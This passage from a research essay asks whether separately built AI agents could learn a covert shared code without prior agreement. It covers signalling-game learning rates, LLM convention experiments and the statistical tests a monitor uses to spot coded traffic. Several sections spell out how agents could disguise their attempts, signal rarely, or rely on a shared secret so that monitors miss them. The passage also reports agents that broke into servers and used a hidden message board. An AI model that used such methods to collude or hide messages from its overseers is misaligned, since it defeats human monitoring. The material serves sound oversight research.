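Carmeli and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0, a setting that removes deliberate randomness, so two copies with nearly the same instructions and images tend to write nearly the same thing. This may explain much of the success of matched pairs more simply than the shared internal representation to which the paper attributes it. In one of the paper's examples, two copies of Qwen2-VL separately assigned identical invented words to the same colours and shapes. Pixtral did almost as well on photographs with its own vocabulary (71%) as with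 the sender's (72%), as one would expect if the two vocabularies were nearly identical. Copies working for different companies would have different instructions and histories, and might agree much less often.

A monitor could exploit the same tendency. The observer scored poorly because it had not been told that the message used a private vocabulary. If it had been told, it could have used the same model to invent a vocabulary, as the receiver did, and would probably have scored about as well.

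Much more capable models have since replaced these three from 2024. The 2025 comparison found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so newer models from different developers may also invent more similar vocabularies. But Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, both newer, still assigned opposite meanings to a lit lamp. Carmeli and colleagues' game also allowed each pair only one message per set of images, so it didn't test what mixed pairs could achieve over repeated rounds.

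## Learning a code from success and failure, and how long it takes

Two agents whose first guesses don't match can still develop a code if they get feedback, because each result helps them decide which interpretations to keep. The time this takes depends heavily on how they learn. For the four warehouses, the theoretical minimum is five rounds, but one of the simplest learning rules usually needs thousands and sometimes never produces a code.

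### Repeating what worked

Game theorists often describe the simplest rule as drawing balls from urns. The sender has one urn for each state, and each urn starts with one ball for every signal. The receiver has one urn for each signal, and each starts with one ball for every act. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends that signal. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs the act marked on it. Both put their balls back. If the act was right, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they used. Otherwise, they add nothing.

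Let *V*(*i*, *j*) be the number of balls for signal *j* in the sender's urn for state *i*. In state *i*, the sender chooses signal *j* with probability

*V*(*i*, *j*) divided by the sum of *V*(*i*, *l*) over all signals *l*.

The players add balls in the same rounds, so the receiver's urn for signal *j* also holds *V*(*i*, *j*) balls for the act that suits state *i*. The receiver chooses that act with probability

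*V*(*i*, *j*) divided by the sum of *V*(*k*, *j*) over all states *k*.

A success in state *i* with signal *j* raises *V*(*i*, *j*) by 1.

Here are three possible opening rounds with two warehouses and two signals, A and B. The last column gives the chance that the next round will succeed.

| Round | State | Signal | Act | Result | Chance of success next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | A | 2 | Right | 51.4% |
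| 2 | 1 | A | 2 | Wrong | 51.4% |
| 3 | 1 | B | 1 | Right | 55.6% |

The pair started with a 50% chance of success. After round 1, the sender's urn for state 2 holds two A balls and one B ball, so the sender will choose A in that state with probability 2/3. After round 3, both players lean towards "A means 2, B means 1". Each further success strengthens this tendency, although a run of luck could reverse it at this stage.

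Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* (2009) that with two equally likely states, the share of successful rounds under this rule approaches 100% with probability 1, and the pair is equally likely to end up with either code. The players don't stay in a pooling equilibrium, where signals carry no information. That equilibrium is unstable because once chance makes both players favour the same code, success strengthens that preference.

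The theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes. Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, ran the two-state game 1,000 times for a million rounds each. The success rate was typically above 99.9%, but three runs were still below 80% at the end and needed more rounds.

### Codes that get stuck

With more than two states, some pairs never reach a perfect code. Barrett's simulations found these failure rates after a million rounds:

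| States and signals | Runs that failed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 21.9% |
| 8 | 59.4% |

A run failed if its success rate was below 80%, although the figure for eight states matches a cut-off of 87.5%.

In one failed run with three states, the sender used two signals for the first state and one signal for both the second and third. When the receiver saw the shared signal, it guessed the second state 62% of the time and the third 38% of the time, so the pair was right in about two rounds out of three. One of the two signals for the first state was redundant, but neither player could gain by reassigning it alone. If the sender began using it for the third state, the receiver would still read it as the first. With four warehouses, a stuck pair would typically be right three times in four.

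More practice helps only up to a point. With four states, 95% of runs had success rates below 80% after 1,000 rounds, and 32% did after 10,000. These rates include the poor early rounds, so they understate how well the pairs were doing by then. But 19% of runs were still below 80% after 100 million rounds. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) proved in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* that the learning rule itself can produce this result. For any number of states and signals, the expected success rate rises on average and levels off, but the pair can settle on a partly ambiguous code.

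Unequal frequencies make this worse. When three states were equally likely, 92% of Barrett's runs ended with a perfect code. That fell to 12% when one state came up 60% of the time and the others 20% each, and none of the 100 runs reached one when the split was 80%, 10% and 10%. A pair that learns only from success gains little by distinguishing two rare states. Unequal frequencies can, however, help agents agree when some signals take more effort to send than others.

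Several changes make the rule more reliable:

- Spare signals reduce the risk. With four states, adding a fifth signal cut the failure rate from 18.5% to 3% in one set of runs. Agents who write ordinary text have plenty of spare signals.
- Removing a ball after each failure raised the success rate for four states from 78% to 99%. With eight states, the same penalty was too harsh, and a smaller one worked much better.
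- Randomly altering the memory of past successes allowed every four-state run to escape within 200,000 rounds if the alterations were large enough.

In *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* (2025), Shearer changed how players consult their memory and proved that the new rule reaches a perfect code with probability 1 for any number of states. The sender considers the signals in a fixed order and decides whether to use each one based on how often it has worked for the current state compared with other states. A signal that already has a meaning is therefore unlikely to acquire a second one. The rule is still slow. In a simulation with five states of unequal frequency, 99.1% of pairs had a success rate above 99.9% after 10 million rounds.

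### A faster rule

People learn much faster than the urn rule predicts. *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* (2021) examines a rule that describes their behaviour better. Under this rule, each player holds one definite code and changes it only after repeated failures. For example, a sender with a patience of three changes the signal for a state after three consecutive failures in that state. The receiver changes its response to a signal in the same way.

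Too little patience can keep players from ever reaching a perfect code. In the two-state game, if both players have a patience of one, they change after every failure and can keep changing at the same time. Of the 16 possible pairs of starting codes, two are perfect, and the other 14 never lead to a perfect one. With a patience of two or three, simulated pairs were nearly perfect within 90 rounds. The study proves that pairs using this rule always reach a perfect code eventually, except in the two-state game when both players have a patience of one.

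Patience protects the parts of a code that already work while the players repair the rest, and it protects a finished code from errors. If both players are impatient, a single misread signal makes both change, which causes more failures and can destroy the whole code.

More states still slow the players down. With ten states, a patience of eight worked best, and pairs were right just over 90% of the time after 6,000 rounds. Pairs also learned faster when the two players had different amounts of patience, particularly when the receiver had more.

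Argiento and colleagues suggest a simpler method, in which the sender chooses an arbitrary code and keeps it while the receiver adapts. Both players would have to know which of them should adapt. The delivery agents could use their roles to decide, but nothing guarantees that both will think of this.

### What the agents must be able to observe

All these rules assume that both players find out whether each round succeeded. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) establishes when strangers can succeed without this feedback. The theory has a user who wants to achieve something and a server who could help but may use an unfamiliar language. A goal is a rule for judging what happens in the world around them. For example, the user could be the customer's agent, and its goal could be to move its orders away from the warehouse that will run short.

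Sudan's *Communication Amid Uncertainty* compares this to a tourist asking for directions in a city whose language they don't speak. The tourist only needs to learn enough of the language to get to the right place. But a tourist who couldn't recognise the destination would have no way of knowing that they had misunderstood the directions.

The theory calls this ability sensing. A sensing test uses only what the user can observe and gives a yes or no answer to whether the goal has been met. Juba, in *Compatibility among Diversity* (2013), explains that a useful test needs two properties:

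- It is safe if a "yes" means that the user has achieved the goal, except perhaps in very rare cases.
- It is viable if, with each possible server, the user has some practical strategy that will produce a "yes".

A test that always answers "yes" is viable but unsafe, and one that always answers "no" is safe but not viable.

Suppose the customer's agent normally orders from all four warehouses. It then stops ordering from one and uses "every order arrived on time" as its test of success. The test is unsafe if the supplier might restock the short warehouse early, because the orders would then arrive on time even if the agent had dropped the wrong warehouse. The test is also not viable if some lorry is late every month, because even the right choice would never pass.

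The main theorem concerns finite goals, which the user either has or hasn't achieved when it stops. For such a goal and a given set of possible servers, some user strategy succeeds with every server if and only if some sensing test is safe for the set and viable with every server in it. Such a test is enough because the user can try one interpretation after another until the test gives a positive result. Viability ensures that this will happen, and safety ensures that the user can trust that result. Conversely, if a strategy succeeds with every server, its decision to stop can serve as the test.

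The theory also includes goals that never end, such as a series of deliveries in which the user succeeds if only finitely many go wrong. For these goals, sensing is sufficient but not always necessary. Goldreich and colleagues found some that a user can achieve with many different servers without meaningful feedback. But this result depends on a definition of success so lenient that a user could fail a billion times first, which would take too long for an agent that wants to pass on news of next month's shortage.

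Juba shows that if a user's test of success is safe with every server capable of helping, it must also be safe with every other server, including dishonest ones. A user that wants to work with any helpful server therefore needs a way to check success that no server can fake.

### Why the search can take so long

Each interpretation that the user tries is a program for conducting the conversation, and there are 2^*L* programs that are *L* bits long. A user may have to search through about a million programs to find a 20-bit one, and about a trillion to find a 40-bit one. This is why the search time is exponential in Juba and Sudan's earlier version of the theory. Goldreich and colleagues don't recommend implementing their solutions, which are meant to show what is possible in principle.

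No general search method, however clever, can be fast with every helpful server. Suppose a server is perfectly helpful to anyone who knows its 16-bit password, but ignores every message that doesn't begin with it. There are 65,536 possible passwords, and each failure rules out only one of them. If the server might be using any of them, the user will need about 32,800 attempts on average, and each extra bit doubles that number.

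Faster methods must therefore rely on knowing something about the server. For example, the two sides may have similar expectations. A server's designer usually has a typical user in mind, and can make the server respond quickly to the strategies such users are likely to try. A user that draws its strategies from a similar distribution will succeed about as quickly as a typical user, apart from a constant factor and a penalty for the difference between the distributions. Juba and Vempala showed in *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning* (2011) that some such shared expectation is also necessary. If no single distribution of strategies works well for all the servers in a set, no user can be quick with all of them.

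Sudan gives a related result for message length. If the probabilities that a sender and receiver assign to each message differ by at most a factor of 2^Δ, they can still communicate using about 2Δ more bits per message than usual, plus a constant. For a factor of four, Δ is 2, so each message needs about four extra bits plus the constant. However, the scheme requires both parties to use the same random numbers, and agents who start from scratch would have to find a public source of them and choose it independently.

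Another way to shorten the search is to look only for small changes to something both sides already understand. Juba describes a computer network that replaces its old message format with an unknown new one. Each device searches for a short "patch" that converts the old format to the new, rather than for a complete new program. The delivery agents could similarly start from ordinary business English and search for small departures from it. But Juba's devices use a shared key to check whether a patch works, and the delivery agents don't have one.

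### The smallest possible number of rounds

A language model with a record of earlier rounds can do more than draw balls from urns, because it can rule out every code that the record contradicts. How few rounds would a perfect reasoner need?

Suppose the supplier's agent chooses one of the *K*! one-to-one codes for *K* meanings and keeps to it. The customer's agent learns only whether each of its responses was right. After *n* rounds, it has one of 2^*n* possible sequences of yeses and noes. Each sequence can lead it to only one conclusion, so to identify any of the *K*! codes with certainty it needs

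2^*n* ≥ *K*!, or *n* ≥ log₂(*K*!).

| Meanings | Possible codes | log₂ of that number | Minimum rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 4.58 | 5 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 15.30 | 16 |
| 16 | about 21 trillion | 44.25 | 45 |

This is the minimum for the worst case, so a lucky guesser may finish sooner. It also assumes the meanings are equally common. If one warehouse ran short far more often than the others, the receiver could guess what the most frequent signal meant without any feedback.

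The signalling game can't quite reach this minimum, because a receiver can test only one pairing at a time. With four meanings, a wrong first guess leaves 18 possible codes, and four more answers can distinguish at most 16. The worst case is therefore six rounds, even if the receiver can choose which signal to test. Simple elimination takes up to three tests for the first signal, two for the second and one for the third, which leaves one meaning for the fourth. With 16 meanings, the same method takes up to 120 tests. A real receiver would also have to wait for the signals it needed to test.

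Some kinds of code can take far longer to learn than this count suggests. Juba and Vempala discuss a family of simple rules for turning one string of bits into another. For strings of 20 bits, there are 2^400 such rules, so counting alone would suggest a minimum of 400 rounds. But if the learner is told only "right" or "wrong", it can make more than 524,000 mistakes in the worst case, because nearly every guess is wrong and a wrong guess reveals almost nothing. If the feedback also identifies one incorrect bit in each wrong answer, the learner needs at most 400 mistakes.

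Better feedback helps in the signalling game too. If the receiver learns the correct meaning after every round, as Selten and Warglien's players did, one round is enough to establish each new signal. Four meanings then take three rounds and 16 take 15, if a different signal comes up each time.

The minimum number of rounds rises if the receiver also has to find the signal. If the signal could be any one of 1,000 features of a message, each with four possible values, there are 24,000 possibilities instead of 24, and the minimum goes up from five rounds to 15. The increase is surprisingly small, but it depends on the receiver already having a list of the right 1,000 features and testing them almost perfectly. The receiver must also suspect that there is a signal, or it has no reason to start looking.

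### Unreliable results and good guesses

An order can change for reasons that have nothing to do with a signal, so some feedback will be misleading. If each yes-or-no result is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, it carries at most

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information. This is the channel capacity of the feedback, the most that each result can convey. Dividing log₂(*K*!) by it gives roughly the number of rounds needed to identify the code with very little chance of error.

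| Results that are wrong | Capacity per result | 4 meanings | 16 meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 bit | 5 rounds | 45 rounds |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 9 rounds | 84 rounds |
| 25% | 0.19 bits | 25 rounds | 235 rounds |
| 50% | 0 bits | never | never |

At 50%, the feedback is no better than a coin toss, and the agents learn nothing however long they continue.

Good initial guesses can reduce the number of answers needed. If the codes have probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, the average number of reliable yes-or-no answers needed is at least the entropy, −Σ *q* log₂ *q*, summed over all the codes. For 24 equally likely codes, this minimum is 4.58. If the receiver instead gives a 50% chance to the code that pairs the warehouses and signals in their usual order, and divides the rest equally among the other 23, the minimum falls to 3.26. If the receiver is justifiably 90% sure of that code,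 it falls to 0.92.

With 16 meanings, a receiver that is 90% confident in one code reduces the minimum average learning time from 44.25 rounds to about 4.9. Focal points and common ground could therefore save two agents far more time than a slightly better learning rule. But the worst case remains the same, because a receiver that favours the wrong code still has to distinguish all the others.

### From rounds to clock time

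Agents can exchange messages in seconds, but they can't learn faster than feedback arrives. The table converts the earlier results to clock time.

| Case | Rounds | One round a second | One round a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 meanings, minimum | 5 | 5 seconds | 5 days |
| 16 meanings, minimum | 45 | 45 seconds | 6 weeks |
| 16 meanings, 25% of results wrong | 235 | 4 minutes | 8 months |
| 10 meanings, patient rule, about 90% success | 6,000 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 16 years |
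| 4 meanings, urn rule, two-thirds of pairs above 80% success | 10,000 | 2 hours 47 minutes | 27 years |
| 16-bit password, worst case | 65,536 | 18 hours | 179 years |

If the only feedback is whether a warehouse runs short at the end of the month, even the minimum of five rounds takes five months, and 45 rounds take almost four years. The delivery agents would learn much faster if they practised on facts they can check at once, such as today's stock levels, and used the code for shortages later. They would also need to remember the results. If neither agent keeps a record between conversations, they have to finish learning within a single conversation or start again in the next.

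Many copies of an agent could learn in parallel and share their results. A company with 100 copies could collect 100 results a day, as long as all their partners used the same fixed code. Running copies in parallel would save less time if each test depended on the result of the one before.

### Agreement in larger groups

The naming game extends the problem from two agents to a population. In a common version, two agents meet at random and one names an object that both can see, inventing a name if it has none. If the listener already knows that name for the object, both agents keep it and forget any alternatives. If not, the listener adds it to its list. Because agents invent names separately, competing names spread through different parts of the population until one replaces the others.

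Because both agents can see the object, the listener gets much better feedback than a plain "right" or "wrong". Verheyen, Beuls and Van Eecke describe a related method in which agents gradually build a common vocabulary through local interactions, without central control. They also tested it with noisy observations and defective sensors.

The total number of meetings has to grow somewhat faster than the population. Everyone must take part at least once before they can all agree, and when pairs meet at random, some agents have to wait a long time for their turn. For a large population of *N* agents, the expected number of meetings until everyone has taken part is about

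(*N*/2) × (ln *N* + 0.58).

This is about 14 meetings for ten agents and 3,700 for 1,000 agents. The number per agent rises much more slowly, from about three to between seven and eight. If many pairs can meet at once, the wait therefore needn't be much longer in a large group. These figures are lower limits because they leave out the time agents need to abandon competing names. A large group trying to keep its code covert would also produce many more messages for a monitor to examine.

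### Adding a monitor

None of these models includes a monitor, so the players can try out signals openly, and thousands of failures only slow them down. Monitored agents would have to make every attempt look like ordinary activity, which would probably leave them with fewer usable signals and more noise.

A monitor that sees the signals and the results can learn the code too. After each round, it can rule out the same codes as the receiver, so it may finish at the same time unless the receiver has feedback or common ground that the monitor lacks. The monitor can also interfere with the learning by withholding feedback or by altering enough messages to make the results unreliable.

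The password argument applies to the monitor too. A secret both agents know could force the monitor into an exponentially long search, but an agent that doesn't know the secret faces the same search.

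## What language-model agents have done without an agreed code

Language models have formed shared conventions in several experiments, but researchers usually gave them a good deal of help by supplying the symbols, telling the agents to build a code, or revealing the right answer after every round. Each kind of help completes part of the five tasks in advance, so we can learn the most about the delivery agents from the experiments that gave the least help.

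### Shortening messages that begin as English

In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained their agents specifically to form conventions. In each round, a speaker described one of four images and a listener tried to pick it out. Both could refer to earlier rounds and their results. Each image came up five times in a 20-round game. During training, the researchers generated four descriptions at a time and taught the speaker to prefer the shortest one that the listener had understood.

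Models without this training rarely adapt in the same way. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), Gemma and Llama models described the same items six times. In the most conspicuous failure, a model repeated its first message at full length.

With human listeners, the trained speaker's descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter over a game, while listeners' success rose by about 15%. The researchers also paired speakers built on Google's Gemma and Mistral's Pixtral with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the listener. These pairs showed similar trends, though Pixtral's messages shrank only from 8.95 words to 7.74 by the fourth repetition. The speaker had to be trained for both success and brevity. Messages grew 7% longer when it was trained only for success, and the listener performed close to chance when it was trained only for brevity.

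The resulting code was open, since a long description of a man in a red jacket can shrink to "red jacket" without anyone agreeing on a new meaning. People had no trouble following the shorter messages and answered faster as the game went on. Pressure to save words therefore doesn't necessarily make messages harder for an outsider to read.

### Inventing a code on instruction

In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had agents communicate without English. They used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, as both sender and receiver. There were eight objects, which differed in colour, shape and size. In each round both agents saw four of them, but only the sender was told which one was the target. The sender then sent a short string of meaningless symbols, and the receiver picked an object. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

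The researchers told the agents to develop consistent conventions and showed both the right answer after each of the 200 rounds. Every agent could see its last 20 rounds. Some also kept a private notebook of up to 150 words, which they rewrote after each round. The table gives average accuracy over the last 50 rounds.

| Possible messages | With notebook | Without notebook |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54% | 54% |
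| 25 | 87% | 75% |
| 64 | 76% | 58% |

Each figure in the first row comes from eight games, and each of the others from only three.

The pairs did much better with 25 messages than with eight, even though 25 messages allow about 44 billion one-to-one codes for eight objects and eight messages allow only 40,320. The number of possible codes mattered little because the receiver saw the right answer and didn't have to search through them. Spare messages helped because a sender that had used one message for two objects could move one of them to an unused message. With only eight messages, a clash like this in the first few rounds usually lasted for the rest of the game. Barrett's simulated players benefited from a spare signal in much the same way.

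These scores make the codes look more complete than they were, because the receiver only had to choose among four objects. Suppose that a sender uses four messages, each for two objects. The second object is among the other three candidates in three rounds out of seven, and then the receiver has to guess. A perfect receiver would still be right

4/7 + (3/7 × 1/2) = 11/14, or about 79% of the time.

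The pairs with eight messages averaged barely more than 49%, the score a perfect receiver could get even if the sender signalled only red or blue.

Most of the errors came from the sender. Many senders used six or fewer messages for the eight objects, and some kept changing what old messages meant, so the receiver couldn't rely on what it had learned in earlier rounds. If a sender had kept one complete code from the start, a receiver with perfect memory would have needed about 14 rounds on average to learn it. The human pairs in Selten and Warglien's experiment also did better when one player kept a steady code.

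Notes seem to help more than a longer memory of past rounds. In single games with 64 possible messages, agents without a notebook scored 52% whether they could see 20 rounds or 40, while a pair with notebooks scored 94% after seeing only ten. In another version, the agents shared a public table of which messages had worked, which a monitor could also read. These pairs learned fastest, averaging 72% in the first 50 rounds, compared with 55% for pairs with private notebooks.

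A follow-up, *Memory Is Communication* (2026), paired copies of Google's Gemma 4 31B for only 40 rounds. Senders wrote messages of one, two or three symbols from a set of three. When targets were random, pairs needed 2.67 symbols on average to reach 85% accuracy over the last ten rounds. When the target nearly always stayed the same between rounds, one symbol was enough, but a receiver could have scored over 95% in that condition by ignoring the message and repeating the previous answer.

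### Numbers in place of words

Agents learn much more easily when they are shown the right answer. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) did not show their agents the right answer in *When Numbers Start Talking*. They had pairs of GPT-4o agents play four standard games in which each player either cooperates or doesn't. In every round, each agent also sent the other exactly ten numbers. The instructions described the numbers as a way to communicate but gave them no meaning. Each game lasted either one round or ten, and in the ten-round games the agents had a record of earlier play.

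The numbers were far from random. The researchers measured this with normalised entropy, the entropy of the symbols divided by its highest possible value. It is 1 if all symbols are equally common and 0 if the sender always uses the same one. In the one-round games, the ordinary decimal numbers the agents sent as messages scored between 0.39 and 0.54, while numbers the same model produced for no purpose scored about 0.96. The agents mostly reused numbers from the table of payoffs, and in one game a single number made up 65% of everything they sent.

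But low entropy doesn't show that the agents communicated. A sender that always repeats one number has an entropy of 0 and tells the receiver nothing, as in the pooling equilibrium. Evidence of a code would have to show that the number depended on what the sender knew or planned, and that the receiver acted on that number. Longer games didn't reliably make the signals more regular either, since the entropy of the decimal messages fell in two of the four games and rose in the other two.

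The agents' choices provide little evidence of a code. Over the ten-round games, cooperation with decimal messages correlated only moderately with cooperation in plain English (0.49), compared with 0.44 for cooperation without messages. When two agents with selfish instructions played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, plain English made them cooperate more, but numbers did not.

Buscemi and colleagues call the numerical messages covert, but anyone could see that the agents were exchanging strings of numbers, so any code they contained was opaque rather than hidden. The main experiments included no mixed pairs of models, because Claude and Mistral models had played too erratically in early tests.

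### A shared name that nobody requested

Agents can also settle on a convention without being told to develop one. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a version of the naming game. In each exchange, two randomly drawn agents each chose one of ten letters. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if not. Each agent then saw its partner's choice and could remember its last five exchanges. The agents' instructions were to maximise their own points and didn't mention a group.

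Every group used a single model, either one of three Llama models or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each group settled on one letter that all its agents used. This took about 15 "population rounds", a unit that grows with the size of the group, except with the oldest Llama model. Groups of up to 200 agents took about as long by this measure.

The letters didn't stand for anything, so the agents had agreed on a choice without building a code. But all ten letters would have worked equally well, and settling on one of several equivalent options is part of establishing a protocol. The experiment shows that models can do this when they can see what their partners chose.

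Pairing agents with random partners may have made this easier. In a version with two letters, Llama 3.1 agents that failed to match nearly always switched to the letter their partner had just used. If both partners do that, they fail again. Given the response rates reported for this model, a fixed pair that mismatched in the first round would match only about 5% of the time in the second. This would rise to about 53% in the third round, mainly because by then the model leaned towards one of the two letters.

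A partner from another developer might favour a different letter, since Ashery and colleagues found that preferences varied between models. They left groups of mixed models to future work. They also found that agents who never changed their choice could get the rest of the group to adopt it. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and on which letter the group had been using. For one Llama model, a single such agent in a group of 48 was apparently enough.

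In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), Barrie and Törnberg object that the models could be recalling the naming game from their training data, since researchers have written about it for years. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues agree that this is an important problem for such studies but say it doesn't explain their main results. The dispute matters a great deal for whether the models discovered the behaviour themselves, but less for whether two agents could agree, because deployed agents would have the same training to draw on.

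### Codes that arise under time pressure

The strongest evidence that models create codes without instructions comes from Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues' *GlossoGen* (2026). GlossoGen is a software platform on which language-model agents must communicate to complete a task. In its main scenario, an alien called a Veyru is ill. One agent is with the patient and can report the symptoms, and another is a doctor who knows the treatment. The Veyru deteriorates if the two take too long to communicate, according to Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), a statement by the project's leaders.

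*AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026) describes agents that started in English. Over repeated rounds, their messages became short strings that people couldn't understand. The agents built these strings from reusable parts and could form new words from them, so the strings were more than a list of abbreviations. By the same account, nobody had told the agents to encode their messages, and they had no reason to hide them.

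New codes arose only under certain conditions:

- The agents needed a reason to be brief.
- They needed a "postmortem" between rounds, in which they could discuss what had happened and agree on conventions.
- They had to run on the most capable current models.

The second condition makes the result weaker evidence about starting from scratch. In a postmortem, agents can propose a code openly, which the delivery agents can't do without giving themselves away. Postmortems also make it much easier to assign and confirm meanings. The code would be opaque to someone who read only the messages, but the postmortems might explain much of it.

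Agents learned an existing code much more easily than they created one. New agents picked it up from use alone, including agents on weaker models that could not have invented it. One strong model might therefore be enough to start a code in a mixed group. This also suggests that a monitor could learn the code by following the conversation, perhaps even if it ran on a weaker model than the agents it was watching.

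The GlossoGen experiment and that of Vaduguru and colleagues both rewarded brevity, but only the GlossoGen agents produced an opaque code. Vaduguru and colleagues trained their speaker in games of 20 rounds, always with a listener that had to recognise an image from ordinary words, whereas the GlossoGen agents could stop and redesign their language. This difference may explain the results, but the studies differ in too many other ways, including the strength of the models, to show that it does.

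Schmidt Sciences also cites a case outside a controlled experiment. During a security evaluation, a team of OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and developed shorthand on a hidden message board. These agents all came from one developer, and hiding a message board is different from writing messages that look ordinary to a reader.

### A secret language, slang or shorthand?

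The case that has attracted the most attention comes from Emergence, a New York AI company that runs simulated towns in which agents hold jobs, earn money, vote and remember what has happened to them. The agents ran on models from several developers, including Claude, Gemini and Grok. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) reports that they developed shorthand and gave words new meanings, and that in some cases people couldn't understand up to half of their messages.

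SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) describes the best-known example. An agent running on a Mistral model wrote "the ledger remembers" as a warning to others. The phrase meant that the town kept a record of what everyone did and that a bad reputation would last. Other agents began using it without being taught it, and it appeared more than 5,000 times. Nobody had asked the agents for new phrases, and the first ones appeared within days.

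News reports differ on what to call this. *La IA ya creó su propio idioma secreto* (Miranda, 2026) describes a secret language that experts cannot decipher. The headline of Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) refers to codes, but the article describes shared slang and obscure phrases. SmarterArticles rejects the idea of a secret language. Tony Thorne, who directs a slang archive at King's College London, read the transcripts and compared them to *Finnegans Wake*. He found a mixture of poetic language, technical language and ordinary metaphor.

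"Slang" fits the published example best. The phrase uses English words in an English sentence, and its special meaning is close enough to the literal one that someone who knows the town keeps a ledger can more or less guess it. The shorthand Euronews mentions sounds more like compressed English. Calling either a separate language would need evidence of new grammar or of new words built from reusable parts, as in GlossoGen.

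"Secret" doesn't seem right either, since the researchers had complete transcripts and nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents were trying to hide what they meant. Much like the drawings in Garrod's experiments, the messages were hard to read because the agents had a shared history that the reader lacked. Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, makes a sounder point when he says that observing a message is different from understanding it.

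The towns are still relevant to independently built models because their agents ran on models from several developers. Showing that such models had come to share a code would require evidence that a phrase passed from one developer's model to another's and kept its meaning. It is unclear how much the agents understood. SmarterArticles says that the phrase came to function "less like a sentence than a stamp", which suggests that some agents may have repeated it out of habit. A count of 5,000 uses shows that the phrase was popular, but showing that it was part of a working code would require changing or removing it and seeing whether other agents then acted differently.

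### Which codes, and between which models

The experiments differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say how much any one kind of help contributed.

| Experiment | Models | Told to form a code? | Feedback | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaduguru and colleagues | Mixed pairs, and pairs with people | Trained to | Right answer | 20 rounds |
| Talebirad and colleagues | Matched pairs | Yes | Right answer | 200 rounds |
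| Buscemi and colleagues | Matched pairs | Told to communicate in numbers | Record of earlier play | 1 or 10 rounds |
| Ashery and colleagues | Groups of one model | No | Partner's choice | About 15 population rounds |
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | Stronger and weaker models | No | Discussion between rounds | Repeated rounds |
| Emergence's towns | Models from several developers | No | Other agents' messages | Days |

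Models from different developers can form open codes together. They already share English, so a shortened description or a new phrase suggests most of its meaning, which is also why people can often follow such codes.

The evidence for opaque codes comes mainly from matched pairs and from agents that could discuss their conventions openly. Separately built models find it harder to start. In the image game by Carmeli and colleagues, inventing a vocabulary gave mixed pairs almost no advantage, though they had only one message to try it in. Talebirad's matched pairs often still had incomplete codes after 200 rounds, even though they were shown the right answer every time. None of these experiments tested a mixed pair with the same help, but it might do no worse, since both sides would have the same record of what each symbol had meant.

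Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Despite Instructions* that some pairings of frontier models, including models from different developers, came to convey a withheld value over repeated rounds without being given a code, while others stayed near chance. Taken alone, Shirnin and Kudelya's finding that hidden signalling was weaker between model families than within one would suggest that independently built agents have little chance of establishing a covert code.

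## How an observer could detect a covert code

If two agents developed a covert code, a monitor would have to distinguish their coded messages from ordinary ones. The monitor could compare messages with normal traffic, check them against what the receiver does later, alter them, or look inside the models.

### How many messages a monitor needs

Suppose a feature of wording appears in 50% of ordinary messages and in 57% of messages from a pair of systems that share a code. A single message with the feature is almost worthless as evidence, because the feature is only 1.14 times as likely if there is a code, but the evidence adds up over hundreds of messages.

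Cachin measured such differences by relative entropy. If *P*(*m*) is the probability of message *m* in ordinary traffic and *Q*(*m*) is its probability in coded traffic, the relative entropy is

*D* = the sum over all messages of *P*(*m*) ln(*P*(*m*) / *Q*(*m*)).

*D* is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and then no test of the messages alone can beat guessing. In the example,

*D* = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.57) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.43), or about 0.01.

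If the messages are independent and the monitor holds its false-alarm rate fixed, its chance of missing the code after *n* messages falls roughly as *e*^(−*nD*). When *D* is 0.01, the chance of a miss falls to about 1% after ln(100)/0.01 ≈ 460 messages.

This rule of thumb works for long message histories but is optimistic for short ones. With 460 messages, a monitor that missed only 1% of codes would also wrongly flag about a quarter of ordinary pairs. Reducing both error rates to 1% takes about 1,080 messages.

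The monitor doesn't have to choose the number of messages in advance. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequential test in which the monitor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by *Q*(*m*)/*P*(*m*) after each message, and raises an alarm if the score reaches 100. An ordinary pair has at most a 1% chance of setting off the alarm, however long the monitor watches. A pair with a code and a *D* of 0.01 sets it off after about 460 messages on average.

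The monitor needs far more messages to detect a weaker signal, because *D* is roughly proportional to the square of the shift. If the feature rose from 50% to only 53.5%, the monitor would need about 1,900 messages. If only one message in ten carried a signal, the overall rate would be 50.7% and the monitor would need about 47,000 messages. But agents that signal so rarely convey less and get fewer chances to learn the code.

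### What the monitor does not know

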